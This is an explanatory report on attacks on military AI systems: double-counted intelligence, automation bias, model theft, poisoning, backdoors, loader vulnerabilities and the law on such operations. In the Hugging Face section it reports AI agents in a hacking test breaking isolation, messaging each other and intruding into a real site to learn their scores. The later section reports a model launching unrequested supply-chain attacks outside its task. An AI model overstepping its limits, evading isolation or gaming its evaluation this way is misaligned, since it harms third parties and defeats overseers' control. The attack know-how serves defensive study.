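Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship is smuggling missile parts, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three reports then arrive saying that it is. A source of this kind makes such a report 60 per cent of the time when a ship is smuggling and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, so each report is three times likelier if the claim is true. In general,

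$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(r_1,r_2,r_3\mid\text{true})}{P(r_1,r_2,r_3\mid\text{false})}$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the reports. If the sources are independent, the fraction is $3\times3\times3=27$. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so they don't change the odds. The first report multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the probability to only 25 per cent. A system that treats the copies as independent will still display 75 per cent.

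Many real sources fall between these extremes. Suppose the second and third sources each copy the first source half the time and investigate for themselves the other half. After the first source reports a claim, each will repeat it with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$ if it is true and $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$ if it is false. Each repetition therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only $0.8/0.6\approx1.33$.

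| Three matching reports | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 27 | 75% |
| One original, two that copy half the time | 5.3 | 37% |
| One original, two copies | 3 | 25% |

Even the probability in the last row is too high if an enemy wrote the original report and would have written it whether or not it was true. The reports then multiply the odds by 1, and the probability should stay at 10 per cent.

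This mistake predates AI. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The laboratories did not exist, and he later admitted inventing them. AI makes such repetition harder to recognise. Software can easily find identical articles, but a language model can rewrite one claim as a news story, a Telegram post and a Spanish blog entry that share almost no phrases.

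Coverage of the Chinese ship is another example. Ynetnews, AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) all repeat CNN, so they add almost nothing to the credibility of CNN's report. Details have also changed in the retelling. Homeland Security Newswire reports that analysts believed the nuclear components were going to Iran, whereas AFP says CNN did not specify the ship's destination. A program that compared the articles might take this extra detail as a sign of a separate source. CNN had four anonymous sources, which is much better than one, unless some of them learned of the incident from the same internal document.

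### How often people catch wrong advice

Armies usually rely on a person to catch such errors, but people often accept wrong advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested it with simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one again without its mark and decided from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. The robot's advice was random, yet when it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

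The participants were not soldiers and were relying mostly on a fading memory, so it was understandable that they deferred to the robot. Experts who can see the evidence do better, but still badly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

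| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Some of those scans may have been hard to read even without the suggestion. The radiologists could also study the original scan, whereas an officer who receives a finished intelligence report may not have the intercepts it is based on.

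People also miss problems when an automated system fails to warn them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor a simulated cockpit whose gauges were always accurate. Some also had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. They missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. A commander whose system raises no alert about a ship may likewise stop looking at it.

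A second reviewer who reads the same polished report as the first will often be persuaded by the same errors, so adding one helps less than it seems. If each reviewer missed half of all errors, the two together would miss a quarter if their mistakes were independent, and more if they tended to miss the same ones.

### Tracing sources and showing doubt

Source lineage records the provenance of each intelligence report, including which other reports it repeats. A decision-support system can use it to group reports that share an origin and count each group once. In the smuggling example, the system would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 27. Developers can also have the system recalculate its recommendation with each origin removed in turn. If removing one informant cuts the probability from 75 to 25 per cent, the officer should know before sending a boarding party.

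Secrecy makes lineage hard to keep. Two agencies may hide the same informant's identity from each other, and a shared system would then treat him as two people. Even if lineage had connected Curveball's reports to one man, someone would still have had to find out whether he was lying.

An army needs independent collection, meaning new evidence that the same deception would not affect. A radar satellite, for example, can check a ship's AIS position without relying on anything the ship broadcasts. Suppose a patrol aircraft photographs the suspect ship's deck, and what the photograph shows is ten times as likely if the ship is smuggling as if it is not. If the probability of smuggling stood at 25 per cent after three copied reports, the photograph raises it to 77 per cent, whereas further copies would not change it. Collecting new evidence takes time, however, and the ship may reach port before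 the aircraft arrives.

Displaying the system's uncertainty, a seemingly obvious remedy, has had mixed results in experiments. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. Showing them the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but did not make their final predictions more accurate. A confidence figure can also be wrong for the same reason as the recommendation, for example if the system counted copies of one report as independent reports.

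Making people reach their own view first may work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several designs in *To Trust or to Think*, including one that asked for a person's own decision before showing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but users gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

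## How can a cyber intrusion steal or alter a model?

An attacker who breaks into the computer that stores a model can copy or change its weights without needing deceptive inputs. Suppose a company trains a general vision model and puts it in a public repository. A contractor downloads it and trains it further to recognise military vehicles, the army runs it in a government cloud, and each drone carries a compressed copy. An attacker could break in at any of these stages.

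| Stage | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, source code | Weights, training code, test results |
| Public repository | Other users' private models | The files that everyone downloads |
| Contractor | The adapted model and the military pictures used to adapt it | Labels, weights, the compressed copy |
| Government cloud | Weights, analysts' questions and the answers | Weights, answers, logs |
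| Drone | The compressed copy, recent pictures | That copy, or every copy if the intruder can reach the update system |

A change made early in the chain reaches more systems. The contractor is the first to add military pictures, so a thief who wants those has to break in at that stage or a later one.

### Why loading a model file can run code

A model file needs to hold only numbers and a description of how they fit together. But a file in Pickle, a common format for saving data in the programming language Python, contains instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild the model. Some instructions fetch a function from the software on the computer and run it on values stored in the file. Developers use this to rebuild unusual parts of a model, but an attacker can choose a function that runs system commands. The commands run while the file loads, so testing the model's answers afterward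 cannot stop them.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found Pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Most of these files are harmless, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on the site in early 2024. Other malicious models that exploited the same weakness were still being found a year later.

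Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold only specified kinds of data and no instructions. They stop this attack, but they can still contain a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers.

Engineers can restrict what a Pickle file may do when they load it by using the "weights only" mode in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. But according to NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could run code even in that mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier. The entry lists GitHub's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the Spanish record, adds a score of 9.8 on an older scale. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

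Restricted loading also blocks some harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a loader called PickleBall rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. Thirty-six of the rejected models were from the YOLO family, the object detectors that Woo and Lee attacked with printed patches. An army that needs one of those models may have to turn off the protection or convert the file.

Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face uses one that compares the functions a file calls with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Such lists are never complete, as *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out, and the same function can have harmless or harmful uses. In one test by Qin and colleagues, this scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about 25 per cent. Their own scanner traces what the file's instructions would do without running them. It wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent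 of 959 harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones.

For an army that checks 1,000 harmless files, that is the difference between about 250 false alarms and 7. The perfect detection score is less certain. Even if the 92 attacks in the test were a random sample, a scanner that misses 3 per cent of attacks would catch all 92 about one time in 16. The researchers also assembled the test set themselves from known attacks, but an intelligence service would try to use an unknown one.

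### Flaws in the software that runs the model

When a model runs on a server, other software receives each request, passes it to the model and returns the answer. That software has to read whatever users send, including pictures and video, so a flaw in an ordinary video decoder can expose the model to attackers.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* describes an attack on vLLM, a popular open program for running language models, that combines two flaws. An operating system normally puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to aim. The first flaw was that vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed one of those places, which cut the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8. The second flaw, in the decoder, let a malformed file overwrite memory outside the space set aside for it. Together, the flaws allowed an attacker to run commands on the server.

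Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the vLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. The attack works against servers that run a video model, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default vLLM installation has no authentication.

An intruder who controls the server can read the weights, because the server has to hold them in memory to use them. They can also read every question and change any answer before the analyst receives it. An isolated network would make this attack harder, because an enemy who plants a video for analysts to process wouldn't normally get the revealing error message back.

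Attackers could exploit a related flaw without sending the server a request. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) records that some versions of vLLM ran code from a model's repository when the server started, even if the operator had not switched on the setting that permits this. A model with its weights in a safe format could therefore still come with harmful code in another file. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

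### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so an intruder who can change its files could reach a very large number of users. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz had earlier accessed other customers' private models because the platform did not separate its users well enough. The same weakness would have let an attacker alter the models.

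Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test would score them.

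No enemy ordered this attack, and its apparent aim was not to sabotage models. But an intelligence service with similar access could replace a popular model with an altered version and wait for contractors to download it. If the repository also displayed the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, the intruder might replace that too. A contractor should therefore get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own site.

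An attacker can sometimes get a tampered model to users without breaking into a system. Reese and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a tampered model under a name users could easily mistake for the original developer's.

### What a thief gains from the weights

The most obvious benefit of stealing a model is avoiding the expense of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model like these, a thief needs only computers and the model's basic design, which they may be able to infer from the weights. The estimated cost of running it is less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safety limits, and the developer cannot monitor or cut off the thief's use of it.

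An enemy who steals a military classifier probably gains more from white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's internals, than from having a copy to use. They can compute an adversarial patch against the real model instead of a substitute and test it thousands of times without appearing in anyone's logs. They can also look for natural weaknesses, such as a vehicle the classifier rarely recognises in snow. If the army trains a replacement on the same pictures, attacks built on the stolen model may still work against it.

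Stolen weights may also reveal some of the training data. A model is often more confident about examples from its training data, so an enemy could run photographs of its own hidden launcher through the classifier and look for unusually high scores, which would suggest that the launcher was in that data. Other attacks try to reconstruct the training images. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites researchers who recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. This was easier because all the pictures with a given label showed the same person. A classifier trained on thousands of different tanks would probably yield only a blurred, generic tank. Images of a new launcher would be at greater risk if the classifier had been trained on only a dozen of them.

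### Theft by asking questions

An attacker can copy a model without breaking in if they can send it enough inputs. This is easiest to see with the simple classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds a constant $b$. If it returns its numerical score, a completely black picture gives $b$, and a picture with only pixel $i$ lit gives $b+w_i$:

$$f(0)=b,\qquad f(e_i)-f(0)=w_i$$

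After 10,001 queries, the attacker has every weight exactly. A deep network has no such simple shortcut. Instead, the attacker sends many pictures $x_j$, records the answers and trains a model of their own, $g_\phi$, to give the same ones:

$$\min_\phi\ \sum_j D\big(f_\theta(x_j),\,g_\phi(x_j)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The copy's weights will differ from the original's, and the copy may behave differently on pictures unlike those the attacker sent. It can still be good enough for designing evasion attacks.

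Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve captain, argues in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a "surprisingly small number of queries" is enough to steal many kinds of model. He adds that attackers can spread the queries over many internet addresses to avoid per-user limits. But he gives no figure, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed only that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

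### A captured drone

A classified network keeps outsiders from querying the drone classifier, but an enemy who captures a working drone can show its camera whatever they like, and nobody limits or logs those queries. If the drone displays its scores, the enemy could show it the 10,001 pictures in the simple example in less than six minutes at 30 frames a second.

If the weights are stored unprotected, the enemy can copy them. A better design encrypts them and keeps the key inside a chip that is hard to open. The enemy then has to attack the chip, perhaps by measuring its power use or the signals it gives off as it works. RAND lists both physically breaking into protected hardware and taking such measurements as ways to steal weights, though its experts disagreed widely about how feasible the measurement approach is.

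If an enemy captures a drone, encryption may delay them long enough for the army to change the model on its other drones. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to fly its mission, so an enemy who can start it up normally can train a copy of the model from its outputs without finding the key.

Their size gives large models some protection from theft. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to send out a two-terabyte model, which gives defenders time to notice. A 100-megabyte drone classifier would take only 80 seconds.

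### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribery and armed break-ins to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. They estimated which attackers could use each method, then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | What it is meant to withstand |
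|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional attackers who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state-level attackers |

An army's main opponents are states, so the last two levels matter most to it. No public audit shows that any leading AI developer has reached either, and two outside estimates put most of them lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, put most of them between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures. The speaker also said that companies do not state their level publicly.

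Companies' own documents give only limited information about how well they protect their models. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels 2 to 4 (SL2 to SL4), but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that it did not specify the measures for meeting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models as threats to prevent. *Closing the AI Security Gap* observes that the roadmap also shows how far Anthropic's current security is from its goals for about a year ahead. Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its network, which resembles an SL4 measure, though RAND's version enforces the limit in hardware.

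The same commentary lists several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. In the most serious one, unauthorized people reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model under restricted release. Access to a model gives an intruder much less than its weights would, but the incident shows that a company's security also depends on its contractors.

These estimates matter to the armed forces too, because an enemy who can't get into the Pentagon's cloud may attack the companies that supply GenAI.mil's models. RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights, not their alteration, so a high level would not by itself show that nobody had changed the model.

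### How AI lowers the cost of an intrusion

AI is making it less safe to assume, as RAND's levels do, that skilled attackers are scarce. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The commentary also claims that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An army that takes weeks to approve the update for a flaw like the one in vLLM would be exposed for most of that time.

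The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks before the model's release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had not asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task the models had been given.

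If each run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A success rate of 6.3 per cent means about 16 runs for each success, and a rate of 29.2 per cent means between 3 and 4. Someone who asked for the attack would probably need fewer. But a simulated network may be easier to attack than a well-defended real one, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. An attacker would have to get round that refusal or steal the weights, which gives states another reason to attempt the theft.

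A criminal group with such a model could attempt operations that once required a state's specialists. Security built to SL3 in 2024 may therefore stop fewer attackers now, even if it hasn't changed.

### What signatures cover

*Sentry* (2025) explains that a developer signs a model by calculating the file's hash and signing that hash with a secret key. The contractor recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the repository can replace the file but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the secret key.

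The signature proves where the file came from but doesn't guarantee that the model behaves well. A developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned pictures would sign the backdoored model in good faith, so the contractor would still have to look for the backdoor.

According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and leave the templates and settings released with them open to editing. A template sets the text that surrounds a user's question when it reaches a language model, so an intruder who edits the template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. Signing every file in the release and checking them all each time the model runs would prevent this attack.

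Compressing a model also creates a gap in signature checks, because the compressed file has a different hash and the developer's signature no longer applies to it. Engineers compress a model to fit it onto a small device by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits each to about 4. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest contractor could sign a tampered version just as easily.

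A user can check a compressed model for tampering by compressing the signed original again and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded compressed models on Hugging Face and found none with enough recorded information to do this. All lacked a full account of the software environment, which matters because small differences in how computers round numbers change the result. In a closer look at four repositories, they supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found one setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested and made the model's text only 0.06 per cent less predictable. A defence ministry could require its contractors to use this setting.

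An exact match shows that the contractor compressed the model honestly. The original could still have been sabotaged, and researchers have built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after compression. The army should therefore test the version that will fly on the drone as well as the one the developer signed.

### Isolation, protected hardware and insiders

An isolated network makes it much harder to send stolen weights out, but models and updates still have to come in. If one arrives as a malicious Pickle file, loading it runs the attacker's code inside the network, where the code can alter other models without an outside connection. RAND includes access to isolated networks among its 38 attack methods and cites Iran's nuclear programme as a heavily protected organisation that suffered a severe breach. Staff can reduce the risk by opening each new file on a separate computer first.

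Some processors can keep a model's weights encrypted in memory, so that even a cloud administrator can't read them, and produce a signed statement of which program ran. This could be useful to an army that rents computers from a company. But these processors will still run a backdoored model, and they can't stop an authorised user from copying a model by using its answers.

Insiders already have much of the access that outsiders must gain, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. Reese and colleagues cite former Tesla engineers accused of taking the code for its driving software to a Chinese company. They also cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who allegedly sabotaged a model's training.

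RAND argues that most staff who use a model never need to read its full weights, so a company can let them send inputs through a narrow interface that makes copying the weights difficult. Apple's system for running AI in the cloud frequently rebuilds its servers, which wipes out changes an insider has made to one of them. Rebuilding would not help if the insider had altered the master copy from which the servers are rebuilt.

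Such controls also cannot protect everything a developer knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal the ideas behind a model, and an employee can pass some of those ideas on in a short conversation.

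## Which states are preparing to attack AI systems, and what does the law allow?

The most detailed public plan for attacking an opponent's AI probably comes from China. PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has discussed the subject for years. An article on 11 February 2020 urged officers to build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms, and said that the contest would begin with control of data (PLA Daily, 2020). That May, another PLA Daily article listed the dangers of using AI in war. It called breaking into a potential enemy's systems normal, and warned that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data.

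On 20 May 2025, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily published an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie on "counter-AI operations". According to Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, Kang and Li expect the United States to rely heavily on AI in a future war and call for ways to disrupt that AI. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe what is probably the same article and say it recommends attacking data, algorithms and computing power all at once.

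The attacks on data include feeding junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's collection, and fitting a vehicle with coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar echo, heat and even engine vibration. The PLA would attack algorithms with inputs crafted to mislead a model or send it on fruitless searches. It would attack computing power by striking data centres or filling the air with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's computers waste time on false signals. Much of this is ordinary jamming, bombing and camouflage under a new name. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Singer and Graham also cite, is closer to adversarial machine learning because its list of techniques includes backdoors and data pollution.

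### Chinese drills and capabilities

The PLA has practised some of the deception. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the Red side set out decoy guns and devices that imitated the signals of real troops. The Blue side fired at them, which revealed its own guns' positions. By the time the umpires stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. Singer and Graham say that the decoys fooled Blue's AI-assisted targeting as well as its sensors, but they don't say how many of the mistakes the software caused, and a human gunner might well have fired at the same decoys.

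In an August 2023 drill, a PLA drone regiment trained its pilots to resist deception by having them tell real targets from false ones. PLA Daily has also warned commanders against depending on AI and recommended war games in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice.

None of this shows that the PLA can corrupt a foreign military model. The evidence on capability consists mostly of purchases and sales. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examined the PLA's requests to suppliers and found an emphasis on detecting American ships, countering satellites, and making and detecting deepfakes. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and software that tests language models for prompt injection. They market the software as a defence, but a team that learns to attack its own models could use the same skills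 on someone else's.

Morris and colleagues report that Chinese officers complain about incompatible equipment, data stuck in separate systems and commanders who can't interpret it. But these complaints are about using AI, which may be harder for an army than attacking an enemy's AI.

In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, US intelligence agencies expected the PLA to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. That forecast covers the use of AI as a weapon, not attacks on AI systems.

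### Russia

Russian military writers have published much about AI but seem to have said less about attacking it. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) examines Russian and Chinese texts from 2014 to 2024 and identifies seven assumptions that Russian authors share. One is that AI could be an asymmetric weapon that offsets Western strength fairly cheaply. Another is that information superiority decides wars, and that manipulating the opponent early on helps to achieve it.

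None of the seven assumptions is about poisoning or tricking a model, though deceiving an enemy's AI would fit both ideas. Some Russian authors are aware of the problem, since they want combat robots that resist manipulation. Puranen and Kukkola caution that debates among Russian theorists don't entirely match what the defence ministry plans, so the journals are weak evidence either way.

Russian troops have painted stripes on trucks, and the Pravda network has published large amounts of text online that chatbots may read. Outsiders can't tell from either activity whether Russia can tamper with a military model.

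### The United States and its partners

In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency said of the weaknesses of autonomous systems, "that's as much opportunity as that is vulnerability". An opinion article, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for a doctrine of AI countermeasures. It proposes polluting language models, exploiting the biases of enemy leaders and using radio-frequency weapons on the computers that run AI. It also suggests guessing where the flaws are by using Conway's law, the observation that a system's design tends to mirror the organisation that built it. For example, if two Chinese departments barely communicate, the software joining their systems may be weak.

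Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the fullest public case for poisoning an enemy's training data in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on the website of the Lieber Institute at West Point. He wants the United States to corrupt Chinese and Russian models in peacetime, for example so that drones misidentify American vehicles. He argues that poisoning costs the attacker little and is expensive for the victim to detect. He thinks an engineer inside the enemy's programme would provide the best access, though recruiting one would also be the hardest and riskiest option.

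Conti's evidence for this is that over 90 per cent of Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay there. This is weak evidence, since people who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories. He also admits that the United States would be exposed to retaliation because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets.

Conti writes that the views in his article are his own, and no public document shows that the US government has adopted them. Under US law, a covert operation of this kind would need a presidential finding and notice to Congress, so an approved one would leave little public trace.

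Taiwan's navy has published a similar proposal. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, Zhang worries that Chinese AI can work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces, and recommends using data pollution and tactical deception to defeat it.

### Why so few attacks are on the public record

Public case collections contain few military examples. MITRE ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI, illustrates attackers' techniques with case studies. In one, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016, and in another, fraudsters beat a Chinese tax system's face-recognition check. Many others are demonstrations by researchers, and most of the systems are commercial. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Intelligent Warfare Theory and AI-Driven Information Warfare* (2025), concerns defence, but it covers armies' use of AI rather than attacks on it.

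Even people who consider attacks on AI systems an urgent threat tend to illustrate them with invented examples. A former leader of the CIA's digital work writes in The Cipher Brief that such attacks "are not theoretical", then asks readers to imagine a drone fooled by a pattern on a vehicle. An article on counter-AI in The Forge, the Australian defence website, opens with a fictional battle set in 2035.

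Secrecy may explain part of the gap. An attacker who announces a backdoor will lose it, and a victim who finds one may keep quiet and feed the attacker false results. But secrecy alone probably can't hide a large number of successful attacks, because secrets leak. Journalists learned within months, for example, that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

Victims may also fail to notice. Suppose a drone's classifier normally misses 10 per cent of trucks, and an attack doubles that. In 20 encounters the drone will miss four trucks on average instead of two. Yet the chance that a healthy classifier misses at least four is

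$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{20-k}\approx 13\%$$

so a commander could easily put the result down to bad luck. Snow or new paint could have the same effect. A larger sample would help, but only if someone later establishes which trucks the drone missed.

Attackers also have easier methods, and the field evidence from Ukraine supports this explanation best. An army that can hide a gun with a dummy or jam a drone's radio link has little reason to spend years placing an agent among the people who label training images. Attackers can also destroy the computers that run AI systems. *AI Warfare*, by Wang, Makanju and Shao, mentions Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026, which required no knowledge of any model.

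Finally, there were few targets until recently. Maven dates from 2017, but GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, and Ukraine began using the Hornet against trucks deep behind the front in 2026. Easier alternatives and the shortage of targets together probably explain most of the lack of recorded attacks so far. That shortage is ending, so if no attacks are recorded for several more years, secrecy and unnoticed attacks will become more likely explanations.

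### When does poisoning count as an attack?

Many of the strictest rules of war apply only to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines as acts of violence against the adversary. China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Changing the labels on training pictures isn't violent in itself, so the legal argument is about its consequences. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by legal experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. By that definition, poisoning a drone's training data so that it crashes is an attack, but poisoning the data so that it overlooks tanks probably isn't. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the broader view that disabling a computer system can be an attack even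 if nothing breaks. That could include poisoning a classifier so that it no longer recognises any tank, since the classifier has arguably lost its function.

The narrow view spares armies a legal review of every harmless trick. Its critics reply that it would let a belligerent ruin civilian systems as long as nobody got hurt. Timing is also a problem, because an agent may poison the data in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply, and the harm may come years later in a war. Conti recommends following the wartime principles from the start, as good policy rather than a legal duty.

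### Making a targeting system misidentify civilians

Poisoning an enemy's classifier so that it labels buses as tanks would be hard to defend. Additional Protocol I requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so the duty applies even if the poisoning itself isn't an attack. The enemy's commander fires the missile and has his own duty to verify the target, but his failure to check doesn't remove the responsibility of whoever poisoned the model to mislead him.

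A more likely case is an operation that aims to hide tanks but also puts civilians in danger. Suppose the enemy's drones observe 950 civilian and 50 military vehicles a day. An unpoisoned classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles as military and misses 10 per cent of the military ones. Crude poisoning raises those rates to 6 and 40 per cent. A backdoor hides 20 vehicles that carry a painted mark and does not change how the classifier labels the rest.

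| Enemy's classifier | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 19 |
| Crudely poisoned | 20 | 57 |
| Backdoored | 23 | 19 |

The backdoor hides slightly more military vehicles and adds no false alarms about civilians, which is a good reason to follow Conti's advice that poison should take effect only in clearly defined military situations. He also advises planners to avoid systems that support civilian life. That second recommendation would restrict poisoning of the open web, which requires the least access, because hospitals and carmakers may train their models on the same pages as an army.

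Even the backdoor could harm civilians later. Once the enemy learns that tanks can pass as civilian vehicles, its commanders may stop trusting the "civilian" label and fire at real civilian vehicles. The law on perfidy exists largely to prevent that loss of trust.

### Ruse or perfidy?

Soldiers may deceive their enemies, and the protocol lists camouflage, decoys and false information as permitted ruses. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law requires him to protect someone or something, while intending to betray that belief. The protocol gives pretending to be a civilian as an example.

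A pattern that makes a classifier report a tank as empty ground is a ruse, since empty ground has no legal protection. The case is harder if a white zigzag on the tank makes the classifier report "civilian", and the tank then drives up and opens fire. An army accused of perfidy could say that a zigzag has no legal meaning, that anyone who looked would still see a tank, and that software can't place confidence in anything. Its accuser could answer that an officer does place confidence in the word "civilian" on his screen, and holds his fire because the law requires him to.

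If an army marks a tank so that enemy software labels it a protected vehicle, the case for calling this perfidy seems stronger than the case against when a human or a weapon relies on that label to decide whom to spare. But the rule against perfidy covers only killing, injuring and capturing, so it doesn't apply if the tank merely gets past the enemy unnoticed. An army can avoid this dispute by making the software label the tank "empty ground" instead. Making a vehicle look like an ambulance carries an extra risk, because misuse of the red cross emblem is unlawful even when nobody dies. It is unsettled whether a pattern that only software mistakes for the emblem counts as misuse.

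### Sabotage in peacetime

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, examined peacetime sabotage of China's AI data in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They think poisoning the data is unlikely to amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits, because most cyber operations cause too little harm. They allow that some sabotage could qualify, and note that many people consider Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, though no state has formally said so.

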